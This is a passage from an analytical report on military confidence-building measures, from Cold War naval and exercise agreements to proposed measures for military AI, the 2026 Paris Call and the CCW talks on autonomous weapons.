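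Eleven other NATO members made similar agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. The United States and China took a weaker step in 1998, when they agreed to hold regular consultations on safety at sea. The agreement did not prevent the collision of 2001 or an incident in 2009 in which Chinese vessels surrounded the American surveillance ship *Impeccable* and two cargo ships stopped in front of it, forcing it to make an emergency stop.

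Pedrozo, who was an assistant to a senior Pentagon official during the talks on the 1998 agreement, argued that rules like those of 1972 would not have helped either. The Soviet and American navies both wanted to sail freely on the high seas, whereas China objects to foreign military surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its coast. In addition, most of the vessels that harassed American ships between 2005 and 2009 belonged to civilian agencies, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover. Pedrozo also argued that an agreement would give the Chinese navy a status it had not earned, but this argument is weaker now that China has more warships than the United States.

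China and the United States accepted a voluntary code for encounters at sea in 2014 and bilateral rules soon afterwards. But the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous ten years combined. China wanted the flights to stop and made them dangerous to convey that. Rules for encounters can prevent misunderstandings, but the crews in these incidents mostly understood each other.

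### Advance notice and observers

Warsaw Pact armies held exercises in and around Czechoslovakia in the summer of 1968, then invaded it in August. An exercise brings troops, fuel and ammunition to the same places as an attack would, so neighbours have to guess which they are watching. If states announce their exercises months ahead and let foreign officers watch, a peaceful exercise looks less alarming and a sudden concentration of troops stands out.

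European states, with the United States and Canada, made these obligations steadily stricter.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna Document, 2011 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises a state must announce | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | At least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Foreign observers | If the host chooses to invite them | Required from 17,000 troops | Required from 13,000 troops |
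| Inspections | None | Up to three a year in each country | Up to three a year, plus visits to check declared forces |

In the Soviet Union, the Helsinki rules applied only to a strip of territory 250 kilometres deep, while the Stockholm rules reached to the Urals. At Stockholm the Soviet Union also accepted inspections that it had no right to refuse. American officers carried out the first inspection in August 1987, at an exercise near Minsk, and found that the exercise matched the Soviet notice. The Vienna Document, adopted in 1990 and revised several times since, added a yearly exchange of data on forces and budgets. It also lets a government ask a neighbour to explain unusual military activity and requires a reply within 48 hours.

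Russia found several ways around the Vienna Document's rules. In 2017 Russia and Belarus said their Zapad exercise would involve 12,700 troops, just under the threshold for observers, though Western governments thought the real number was several times higher. The organisers could officially stay under the limit by dividing a large exercise into several smaller ones. The document also waives the 42 days' notice for exercises held without warning to the troops involved, an exception meant for tests of readiness. Russia began holding very large exercises of this kind in 2013.

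Inspections depended on the cooperation of whoever controlled the territory. In March 2014, armed men stopped a group of foreign officers from entering Crimea, although Ukraine had invited them under the Vienna Document. The following month, separatists in the eastern town of Sloviansk seized a German-led inspection team and held it for about a week.

In January 2022, with more than 100,000 Russian troops near Ukraine, Russia turned down a Latvian request to inspect the Smolensk and Bryansk regions, citing the pandemic. On 11 February, Ukraine formally asked Russia to explain the build-up. Russia missed the 48-hour deadline to reply, did not attend the meeting that Ukraine then called, and invaded on 24 February.

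The Vienna Document could not have prevented Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, because Russia was not acting on a misunderstanding. Its refusal to explain its military build-up beforehand might still have served as a warning, but Russia had also refused to explain a similar build-up in April 2021, and no invasion followed that spring. The governments that predicted the invasion relied mainly on satellites and intercepted communications.

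An example with invented numbers shows when a missing notice is informative. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a neighbour's next big exercise will be cover for an attack. A peaceful neighbour announces 95% of its exercises, and one planning an attack announces 60%, in order to look normal. If a notice arrives, the chance of an attack falls only to

(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 7%.

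If no notice arrives, it rises to

(0.1 × 0.4) ÷ (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 47%.

Suppose that peaceful states are careless and also announce only 60% of their exercises. The chance of an attack then stays at 10% whether a notice arrives or not. A notice can never reassure a government much if an attacker would send one too. The system is better at raising an alarm, but a missing notice is a useful warning only if peaceful states follow the rules nearly every time. Russia used the exceptions so often in peaceful years that its later silence was harder to interpret.

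### Annual reports under the Biological Weapons Convention

The members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged annual reports since 1987. The reports describe laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs, biological defence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, vaccine factories and any past weapons programmes. *BWC Confidence-Building Measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, 2024) explains that the reports were meant to increase confidence in a treaty that has no means of verifying compliance. A foreign government that sees a new high-security laboratory on a satellite photograph can look up its stated purpose in the reports.

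For most of the system's history, only a minority of members reported. CBW Events (2025) counts 106 reports in 2023, the first year with more than 100, and 113 in 2024, when roughly 60% of the about 190 members reported. Many of the missing states probably have little to declare and few officials to fill in the forms. A missing report is therefore hardly grounds for suspicion, and the same is true of a missing notice when peaceful states often forget to send one.

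False reports are a worse problem. The Soviet Union's first reports omitted the weapons work that Biopreparat was secretly doing at the time. Shearer and colleagues also found that few people analyse the reports, and the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA) makes a report public only if the state agrees (*CBM statistics*, 2024). *CBW Events* suggests that some governments may not bother to report because they cannot see what the reports achieve.

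The reports still give a suspicious government specific statements to ask about, and a state found to have lied in them cannot easily claim a misunderstanding. But members have had to use them in place of verification, and they are a poor replacement for it. A working group of members is now considering better reports and verification together, according to the text of its mandate in UNIDIR (2026).

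### Cyber measures: CBMs for a new technology

A country under cyberattack often cannot tell whether the attacker is a foreign government, a criminal gang or a third country posing as another. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which also oversees the Vienna Document, tried to reduce the danger this creates with eleven voluntary measures in 2013 and five more in 2016. Under these measures, states share their policies and doctrines, name officials to contact during an incident, consult each other when they suspect an attack and report weaknesses in software.

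The United Nations extended part of this worldwide in May 2024, when it opened a directory of contacts for cyber incidents. Each participating state can list a diplomat and a technical expert, and the UN sends test messages to check that these contacts reply. More than 100 states had joined by 2025. The directory may be most useful to small countries, which would otherwise not know whom to call in other governments.

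These measures have done little to restrain deliberate attacks. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their risk reduction centres for cyber incidents as well. The Obama administration used the channel in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering further in the presidential election. Russia received the warning, but it is unclear whether it changed Russia's behaviour. Russia had also accepted all sixteen OSCE measures, but in February 2022, about an hour before its troops invaded Ukraine, it disabled thousands of satellite modems there and elsewhere in Europe.

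In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto (2025) concludes from research on cyber CBMs that even unfriendly states are likely to exchange doctrines and explain how they organise their cyber forces, but unlikely to let rivals watch their cyber exercises. A method of breaking into a network may stop working once the target knows about it, unlike a tank, which still works after a foreign officer has seen it.

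Cyber CBMs also came late, several years after states had begun to attack each other's networks. Delay matters less for a CBM than for a ban, because a CBM does not require anyone to give up a weapon. Waiting may even help with rules on encounters. The Incidents at Sea Agreement could list the manoeuvres to forbid because crews had spent a decade performing them, and nobody could have written that list in 1955. A directory of contacts requires no such experience, so states can set one up before they know what will go wrong.

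### Whether CBMs improve relations or follow them

Critics argue that rivals accept CBMs when their relations are already improving, so the measures get credit for a peace that political leaders brought about. Marie-France Desjardins's *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* (1996) warned against overselling them. Puscas cites her on the common problems: states carry out only the parts of a measure that suit them, deceive each other, or change course when their domestic politics changes.

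The history of the European measures is good evidence for the critics' view. States agreed on the Helsinki measures during the détente of the 1970s, on the Stockholm measures after Gorbachev came to power, and on the first Vienna Document a year after the Berlin Wall fell. The obligations were strictest when war was least likely and failed when it became likely again. Similarly, in the recent American experience with China, risky intercepts fell sharply after President Biden met Xi Jinping in November 2023, although the rules had not changed since 2015.

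The Canadian scholar James Macintosh went further and argued that more information can make relations worse (reported in Griffiths, 2000, *Maritime Aspects of Arms Control and Security Improvement in the Middle East*). If a country already fears its neighbour, a detailed list of the neighbour's new tanks may confirm the fear. On this view, openness helps only when influential people on both sides have begun to think differently about their security.

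But CBMs have also come out of periods of bad relations. The hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis, the most dangerous of the Cold War, and the Americans proposed talks on incidents at sea in 1968, the year the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia. In both cases the governments feared an accident and wanted to prevent one despite their hostility.

The best reply to the critics comes from events at sea in the early 1980s. If Chai's date for the figure of 40 incidents is right, relations that year were about as bad as at any time since the Cuban missile crisis, so better relations cannot explain why there were fewer incidents than in the late 1960s. If Pedrozo's earlier date is right, détente might explain the drop. The Soviet Navy's response to a complaint under the agreement after the airliner was shot down also supports the reply, because it stopped harassing the search ships in the middle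 of a political crisis.

This evidence suggests that CBMs can reduce accidents between hostile states when both want to avoid them. There is much less evidence that CBMs make hostile states friendlier. The strongest example may be Stockholm, where the Soviet Union accepted compulsory inspections a year before it accepted far more intrusive ones in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The inspections near Minsk gave both armies some practice with them, but Gorbachev wanted both agreements for the same reasons, so the Stockholm measures may have contributed little to the treaty.

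### What keeps a CBM working in a crisis

Chai and Griffiths both list reasons why the Incidents at Sea Agreement lasted, drawing largely on Winkler's research. The reasons include a shared interest in avoiding collisions, simple rules, talks between naval officers instead of diplomats, careful preparation and little publicity. Explanations based on one success are hard to test, but failures elsewhere help show which reasons matter most.

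A shared interest appears to be essential for confidence-building measures to work. China and the United States had professional officers, regular consultations and, after 2014, simple rules, but China wanted American surveillance flights to be risky. In February 2022 Russia wanted Ukraine to be uncertain. The Soviet Navy, by contrast, had an extra reason to protect the agreement. An American officer who attended the meetings thought Soviet admirals valued it because dealing directly with the US Navy set them apart from the other Soviet services.

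A CBM also needs regular use in quiet times. The operators who tested the hotline every day and the officers who met every year knew whom to contact and what a normal reply looked like. When Russia warned the United States of its missile launch in 2024, it followed a procedure that both countries had used for decades. The line between South Korea and China had no such routine, so nobody knows how it would work in a crisis.

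Governments must also avoid cancelling talks as a punishment. The United States nearly did so in 1980, and in August 2022 China suspended several military dialogues, including the one on safety at sea, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Cancelling a meeting is an easy way to show anger, but it does the most harm when the danger of an accident is highest. Low publicity helps, because cancelling a meeting that few people have heard of is a weak protest. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) records that the two navies were still holding their annual review in May 2021, seven years after Russia seized Crimea.

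Keeping a CBM away from politics also limits what it can do. Naval officers could agree to stop shining searchlights at each other, but they had no authority to settle a dispute over Afghanistan. Leaders have that authority, but even answering the telephone is a political act for them. Rivals therefore need both technical and political channels, and the technical ones are more likely to stay open.

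## Confidence-building measures designed for military AI

Governments designing confidence-building measures (CBMs) for military AI may not yet know which accidents to prevent, whereas the navies that wrote the Incidents at Sea Agreement could draw on experience. In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) argue that states cannot be certain how a new technology changes the unspoken rules of warfare until they have fought with it. They think international talks could speed up this learning, though Cold War CBMs would need adapting.

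More detailed proposals followed. *AI and International Stability* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2021) reviewed a long list of possible CBMs and the drawbacks of each. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) collected ideas from a workshop that OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, held for AI companies, academics and officials. Puscas (2024) asked a group of governments how acceptable and useful each of ten proposals would be.

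### The errors that AI adds

People trusted faulty readings under pressure long before modern AI. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board, after its crew mistook the plane for an attacking fighter. Shoker and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system at first identified the airliner as military and that the crew kept to this reading after the system corrected it. The US Navy's investigation put more of the blame on the crew, finding that the system's data were accurate and that people under stress had misread them. The commander of a nearby ship, the *Sides*, correctly judged that the plane was civilian but did not pass this on because he assumed the *Vincennes*'s more advanced equipment was right.

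AI could make such mistakes more common, because armed forces want it partly to find targets faster, which leaves people less time to check the results. It is also more likely to fail in conditions unlike those in its training data, and there is little data on rare events such as the start of a war.

A second danger is that neither side may be able to tell why an uncrewed system acted as it did. A human captain can follow an instruction like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". Horowitz and Scharre wrote in 2021 that no AI system could understand such broad instructions. Language models have since become much better at this, but a rival watching a drone still can't tell whether a person ordered its last move, the software chose it or a malfunction caused it. If the drone has lost contact with its base, its own commanders may not know either, and they cannot call it back.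 Horowitz and Scharre compare this to the Battle of New Orleans in 1815, which British and American troops fought two weeks after negotiators had signed a peace treaty in Europe, because the news had not arrived.

Automated systems can also react to each other faster than people can step in. In May 2010, trading programs helped push American share prices down 5 or 6% within minutes, and prices recovered almost as quickly. A stock exchange can halt trading when this happens, but nobody has the authority to halt a clash between two countries' drones.

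Finally, a government that fears falling behind may field a system before testing it properly. Horowitz and Scharre think such pressure may have hurried the introduction of gas in the First World War. If each government cuts its tests short because it expects the other to do so, both field weapons that are more likely to cause an accident, and neither gains a lead.

### Rules for encounters between uncrewed systems

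Horowitz and Scharre's main proposal is an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Navies and air forces would agree on how their uncrewed vehicles should behave when they meet, tell each other about deployments in disputed areas, and discuss incidents afterwards, perhaps over a hotline. The forces would disclose where the vehicles operate and how they react, but not the vehicles' code.

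An older model for the agreement is prize law, which European states developed from the 12th century for warships and privateers out of contact with their governments. It governed which ships a captain could attack, how ships identified themselves and what happened to captured crews. An agreement on drones could fail if following it is too dangerous, as following prize law was for submarines, or if one side wants incidents, as China did in its encounters with American aircraft. Still, a Chinese officer, Senior Colonel Zhou Bo, proposed confidence-building measures on military AI in 2020 and cited the 1972 agreement as an example.

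A government could also announce a rule unilaterally. Horowitz and Scharre suggest a declaration that an autonomous ship will return fire if fired upon. If every navy did this and none of its ships fired first, nobody would have a reason to start shooting. But the rule depends on the software recognising an attack correctly. If one ship mistakes a flare or a radar fault for gunfire, it will fire on the other ship, which will return fire as its government promised.

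Armed forces could mark their autonomous vehicles with paint, lights, flags or radio signals so that others can recognize them. Pilots already use signals to show what they have. A fighter pilot may tip a wing to show the missiles underneath, and the other pilot can believe the signal because the missiles are visible. A light that means "autonomous" offers no such proof, because a navy could switch it on to disown a deliberate provocation or leave it off to hide what the vessel can do. Many vehicles also switch between remote control and autonomy during a mission, and even their operators sometimes misunderstand which mode is on.

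Honest marking also has a drawback. Rivals may be more willing to seize or destroy a vehicle if they know nobody is on board, since seizing a crewed one would be a far more serious act. In December 2016, a Chinese navy crew seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and returned it five days later. Iranian forces briefly seized American sailing drones in 2022.

Governments could instead keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, such as demilitarised zones, airliner routes or waters that two countries both claim. Each would disclose only that it was staying away. But the most dangerous areas are those whose ownership is disputed, and a government may fear that keeping its systems out will look like giving up its claim. Horowitz and Scharre therefore expect such a rule to work best where both sides already acknowledge the dispute and have some arrangement for avoiding clashes.

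Indian and Chinese troops, for example, generally avoid using firearms along their shared border under agreements from 1996 and 2005. In June 2020 they fought there with clubs and stones, and at least 24 soldiers died. Horowitz and Scharre think the agreements probably kept the number of deaths down. A similar rule for drones would be easier to check if it banned all uncrewed vehicles from the area rather than only autonomous ones, because a border guard can see that a boat has no crew but not whether someone is steering it remotely.

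### An encounter between two uncrewed vessels

Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, notes from a workshop on confidence-building measures, opens with American and Chinese uncrewed systems gathering in the South China Sea. A smaller, hypothetical example makes it easier to see what each measure would do.

Countries A and B both claim a reef, and each patrols it with an uncrewed vessel that carries a gun and may fire only if fired upon. The two vessels are 1,000 metres apart, each travelling at 20 knots, or about 10 metres a second, on courses that would take them safely past each other. Then A's vessel turns across the path of B's because its software has misclassified glare on the water as an obstacle. The gap is closing at about 20 metres a second, so the vessels will meet in roughly 50 seconds.

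| Time after the turn | Without an agreement | With an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| First minute | B's vessel swerves the same way as A's, and they collide | A's vessel broadcasts a fault signal. B's vessel slows down, turns to the agreed side and keeps its gun pointed away, and they narrowly miss |
| First hour | B's officers think A has tried to ram their vessel. B's diplomats call A's embassy, where nobody has heard about it | A's duty officer calls a named officer in B, reports a suspected fault and orders other vessels of the same type back to port |
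| First day | Both navies send crewed warships to recover the wreckage, and both governments publish video blaming the other | A tows its vessel away after telling B which ship it is sending |
| First month | A insists that nobody ordered the turn, and B does not believe it | A gives B a log of the vessel's position, speed and signals, and accepts responsibility |

The agreed signals are the only measure fast enough to prevent the collision. Even with a perfect satellite link, an officer on shore would have less than a minute to notice the turn, understand it and respond. A ship that cannot manoeuvre already signals this with two red lights at night or two black balls by day, and an uncrewed vessel could broadcast the same message by radio. But it can do so only if its software detects the fault, and software that has mistaken glare for an obstacle may not detect one.

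If no signal comes and the vessels collide, the named contact and the rule on responsibility matter most. The contact gives B an explanation before its government has publicly called the collision an attack. But the caller must be able to prove who they are, because software can now imitate an official's face and voice in a live conversation. In March 2022, a fake video showed the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to surrender. The two navies could guard against impersonation by exchanging cryptographic keys in advance and using them to sign their messages.

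The rule on responsibility would make each state answer for what its vessels do, whether or not a person ordered it. B would not have to prove that A meant to hit its vessel, and A could pay for the damage without admitting to an attack. In 1996, the United States similarly agreed, without accepting legal liability, to pay $61.8 million to the families of the people killed on the Iranian airliner. That settlement took eight years, and a rule agreed beforehand might have shortened the dispute.

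Such a rule is especially useful for AI because the cause of a fault may remain unclear. Fujimoto and Benz note that governments traditionally resolve a misunderstanding by discussing the evidence until they agree on an explanation. But AI can fail in ways nobody can explain convincingly, and its owner cannot guarantee that the failure won't recur. A's log would show when the vessel turned but might not show why it turned.

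The rule could also make the fault signal more believable. Suppose that out of 100 sudden turns, 70 are faults and 30 are deliberate harassment, and that vessels send the signal in 56 of the 70 faults. If harassers face no penalty for lying, they might send it just as often, in 24 of their 30 turns. B then learns nothing from the signal, because 30% of the turns with a signal are deliberate (24 of 80), the same share as among all turns.

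Now suppose that anyone who sends the signal has to withdraw that type of vessel from the area for a week and hand over the vessel's log. If the harassers then send it in only 3 of their 30 turns, 3 of 59 signals are false, or about 5%. B can usually believe the signal and hold back. It still can't treat every turn without a signal as an attack, since 14 of those 41 turns are faults.

None of this would help much if A wanted a collision, because A could ram B's vessel and decide the collision was worth what it paid for the damage. But A could no longer avoid responsibility by blaming the software.

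### Testing standards, weapon reviews and notice of exercises

Encounter rules limit the harm from a faulty system, while other proposals aim to keep armed forces from fielding one. Defence ministries could state publicly that they test AI thoroughly, publish the steps they follow or agree on common standards. They would not have to disclose the results for any particular weapon. However, a ministry could publish an impressive procedure and not follow it. Horowitz and Scharre think public statements are more convincing when a government also spends money on testing.

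Many states also have lawyers review each new weapon to check that their forces could use it legally. The United States encourages other countries to hold such reviews but does not publish its own reviews of specific weapons. Puscas suggests that governments describe how they conduct reviews and which departments take part, and pay to train reviewers in countries that have few. Shoker and colleagues propose that governments disclose even less, either by naming the officials who must approve a worrying capability or by just listing the capabilities that need their approval. Rivals would then at least know which systems a government considers risky.

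Developers could go further and give rivals a system card, a document that describes what an AI system is for, where it fails and how it performed in tests. But outsiders usually cannot check a card, and a military has reasons both to exaggerate and to understate what its systems can do. Even an accurate card may not settle whether a system acted autonomously in a particular attack. In 2021 a United Nations report described the Turkish-made Kargu-2, a drone used in Libya, as a lethal autonomous weapon, and experts argued over whether it had attacked on its own. A card could have listed the drone's modes but could not have shown which one its operators had switched on.

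Sharing testing methods raises a harder problem because better tests may also help a rival build better weapons. Shoker and colleagues are not very worried about this because they treat safety and performance as separate fields of research, which is why AI companies often publish their safety work while keeping other work secret. Horowitz and Scharre are more worried because a more reliable weapon is also more effective. They are probably right about most weapons, though a method for making a chatbot refuse dangerous requests may do little to improve a missile. Whether a government should share its methods therefore depends on whether it fears an accidental war more than defeat in a deliberate one.

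Armed forces could also announce exercises that involve large numbers of autonomous systems. The Vienna Document's main thresholds are based on numbers of soldiers and tanks, so an exercise with a thousand drones and a few hundred people might not reach them. A new rule could set a threshold for uncrewed vehicles and require the organisers to disclose the dates, the area and whether the vehicles will practise choosing targets themselves. Observers could confirm the number of vehicles but not whether they were choosing their own targets. States could also evade the rule, as Russia evaded the Vienna Document, or practise in simulators, which observers could not watch.

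### Sharing incidents and practising together

Airlines and hospitals report accidents and near misses so that others can avoid repeating them. Shoker and colleagues propose a similar database for AI failures that affect international security. Armed forces already publish some of their accident investigations. In 2017 the American destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, partly because new touchscreen controls had confused the crew, and ten sailors died. The published investigation gave other navies a chance to check their own controls.

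Workshop participants could not agree on what would count as an AI incident, why anyone would report one or how to verify reports. For example, a new and dangerous ability in a model is a different kind of event from a large campaign of misuse. The public databases that existed in 2023 relied mainly on journalists, who rarely learn about failures in secret military systems. A trusted third party could collect reports and remove the names, as national computer emergency teams do for cyberattacks. But a state could still report only trivial failures, or use the system to publicise a rival's failures.

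Joint exercises would let officials practise before a real incident. In a table-top exercise, they work through an imaginary crisis together and explain what they would do. In joint red teaming, experts try to make a system behave dangerously and compare what they find. NATO's cyber defence centre already runs an annual exercise called Locked Shields, which brought together more than 2,000 people from 32 countries in 2022. Shoker and colleagues suggest adding AI to it, though this would mostly help allies. Rivals could learn more from each other, but they also have more to hide. For example, an officer who describes how their navy would respond to a drone shows the other side how far it can go.

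Experts outside government can talk more freely than officials. Diplomats call meetings between such experts Track II dialogues, and several on military AI were under way by 2021. These meetings carry little risk because the participants disclose their own views and cannot commit their governments, but this also limits the benefits. Governments can easily ignore the experts' recommendations, and some experts may simply repeat their government's position. Horowitz and Scharre see a longer-term benefit because some participants later become officials.

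### What governments said they would accept

In May 2024, Puscas asked officials from all the United Nations' regional groups to score proposals from 1 to 4, first for political acceptability and then for likely impact.

| Proposal | Acceptability | Expected impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish lessons from testing | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold unofficial exchanges between experts | 3.5 | 3.2 |
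| Hold regular military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Pay to train weapon reviewers | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Agree on principles for the riskiest uses of AI | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publish how weapon reviews work | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Agree on a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Create a United Nations expert group on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Officials most readily accepted a measure that each country can carry out alone, but they expected the greatest impact from joint principles, which would require commitments. Military talks ranked near the top for both acceptability and expected impact. The code of conduct may have done less well because some governments want a treaty on autonomous weapons and fear that a code would replace it. Small delegations also worried about having to attend too many meetings.

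These scores are only a rough guide, because most of the differences are small, the group did not represent all governments, and officials were rating ideas without committing to them. The averages also do not show whether any particular pair of rivals would accept the same measure, which matters more for a CBM than general approval.

### Objections specific to AI

Horowitz and Scharre argue that an agreement can regulate what a vehicle visibly does, even if nobody can see from outside whether it is autonomous. B's navy can tell how close A's vessel came and whether it sent a signal, without knowing what was steering it. This approach works for rules on distance, signals and closed areas. It does not work for a promise that a person will approve every shot, because a shot looks the same whether or not someone approved it.

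Some officials at Puscas's workshop also worried that states have not agreed on what AI is. Others replied that states had developed CBMs for outer space without defining a space weapon. Rules on visible behaviour also avoid most of this problem, since they can apply to every uncrewed vehicle.

Software can also change overnight. If A has declared that its vessels fire only on a human order, an update can make that false without B noticing. Critics of the annual reports under the Biological Weapons Convention have raised a milder version of this problem, warning that scientific advances could make the forms outdated. An update can also introduce the same fault across a whole fleet at once, so a type of vessel that has behaved well for years may suddenly become dangerous. Rules on behaviour still apply after an update, but B's past experience of A's vessels becomes a less reliable guide. States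 could promise to report any update that changes who authorises the use of force. A rival could not verify that the promise was being kept, but a government caught lying would find it harder to convince others the next time it gave an assurance.

Even complete openness would leave some uncertainty. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers often cannot tell how a system reached its output, so it can behave in ways no one expected even if they disclosed its purpose honestly. Hotlines and regular talks suit this problem better than exchanges of technical data because officials can use them after such behavior occurs.

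Disclosure can also help attackers. If B knows that A's vessel always gives way at 500 metres, B can drive it off the reef with a few fishing boats. An incident report may describe a weakness before engineers have fixed it. Navies could delay such reports until the repair is done, as companies usually do with software flaws, and disclose only what others need to avoid an accident. These steps cannot remove the problem entirely, because the predictable behaviour that prevents collisions also makes a vessel easier to drive away than one whose human captain can decide when to stop giving way.

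Private companies often know the most about how military AI works. They lead AI development, a role governments had with nuclear weapons, and many now work with defence contractors. According to Romansky, this makes it harder for states to judge how advanced their rivals are. Shoker and colleagues add that diplomats may struggle to give assurances about capabilities they don't know exist in their own countries. A navy, for example, may not know that a supplier has changed the model inside one of its systems.

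Governments could require suppliers to report changes to their AI systems and any serious faults, but companies may fear that reporting will lead to lawsuits or lost business. American export law also restricts what companies may tell foreigners about some military technology. An agreement between two navies would therefore need matching clauses in their contracts with suppliers, and each government would have to decide which reports its rival may see.

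### The Paris Call of November 2026

Governments and companies made a joint promise about AI incidents in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which came out of a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories and invites others to join. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out one company, Sakana AI. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI.

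The signatories commit to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". They call rapid alerts essential and want to agree on how to classify incidents. Companies and governments would share alerts about serious cyber incidents, failures to control AI and other signs of serious harm, both among themselves and with each other. This could help with two problems the 2023 workshop left open: what counts as an incident and how to involve the companies that find out first.

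The declaration's detailed wording is much weaker than the heading. The signatories only "recognize the value" of improving existing arrangements and of exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. They set no deadline for an alert and name no organisation to receive it. They also agreed on no shared limits on risk, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The declaration is political, so a signatory that stayed silent about an incident would not break a treaty.

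The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. The promised alerts would therefore pass mainly between friendly governments, although the most dangerous misunderstandings are likely to arise between rivals.

The declaration also does not mention military AI. It covers the most advanced general-purpose models, some of which armed forces use, so a company's warning about a fault in one of them could reach a defence ministry in time for it to act. Militaries are much less likely to warn companies, because a navy that discovers a fault during a secret operation has strong reasons not to disclose it.

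## Autonomous weapons: negotiations while the weapons were being fielded

The main international talks on military AI concern autonomous weapon systems and take place within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW's members banned blinding lasers in 1995, when armies had little more than prototypes. When the talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014, armed forces already owned a few weapons that could pick their own targets, mostly for defence against missiles. By November 2026, when the CCW's members met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty, armies were using AI to find or follow targets in several wars.

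### Two timelines

| Year | Talks | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | Experts hold three informal meetings | Warships already have guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles |
| 2019 | States agree on 11 guiding principles | Israel and others sell drones that search for radars and attack them |
| 2021 | A review conference fails to agree on treaty negotiations | A United Nations report describes a drone used in Libya as autonomous |
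| 2023 | The General Assembly approves its first resolution on the subject | Israel uses AI to recommend targets in Gaza on a large scale |
| 2024–2025 | An expert group works through a draft text | Drones in Ukraine steer themselves through the last part of an attack |
| 2026 | States agree on a definition in September, but not on treaty negotiations in November | The United States strikes more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of a war |

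The CCW's members created a formal expert group in 2016, after the three informal meetings, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The early talks produced principles that every government could accept without changing any of its weapons. One, from 2019, holds that people must stay responsible for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines" (quoted in Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, 2026).

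The review conference of December 2021 was supposed to go further, but Kahn (2021) reports in *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* that the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel were among the countries that opposed this. The conference told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to the United Nations (2022). Two years later, governments gave the group until 2026 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding.

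### Which functions are already in service

Armed forces began to automate the steps of an attack at different times, so the period before deployment has no single end date.

| Function | First used | Stage by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firing automatically at incoming missiles | About 1980, on American warships | Adopted |
| Searching for radars and attacking them | 1990s, with Israel's Harpy drone | Adopted by several armed forces |
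| Recommending targets to people | On a large scale by 2023, in Gaza | Adopted by Israel and the United States |
| Steering a drone to a target that a person chose | By 2024, in Ukraine | Spreading quickly |
| Choosing which vehicles or positions to attack | Reports from Ukraine since 2023 | In use, but apparently not widespread |
| Choosing which people to attack | Disputed reports since 2021 | Unclear, probably rare |

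Automatic missile defences caused little controversy, because they protect a small area and their crews can switch them off. But in 2003 American Patriot batteries in Iraq mistakenly shot down a British aircraft and an American one, killing three airmen.

In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link to a drone just before it hits. Many drones therefore let the pilot mark a target on a screen, and software tracks it for the last few hundred metres. These drones are not autonomous weapons because a person still chooses the target, though a software update could make them autonomous. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker said that its drones had carried out some attacks without an operator. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that selects targets itself. Neither source is neutral, since Saker was selling drones and Ukrainian intelligence had an interest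 in exposing Russia.

Journalists disagree about how widely autonomous weapons have been deployed, partly because they use the term differently. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, writes that their deployment is growing in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars, but most of the drones in those wars have human pilots. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) is more careful, reporting activists' view that drones able to strike independently have appeared in "some select instances" but not widely. In August 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC warned that the world was "dangerously close" to machines targeting humans by themselves, according to The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*. Supporters of a treaty have reason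 to describe the danger as close but not yet here, because a treaty would then be urgent and could still prevent it.

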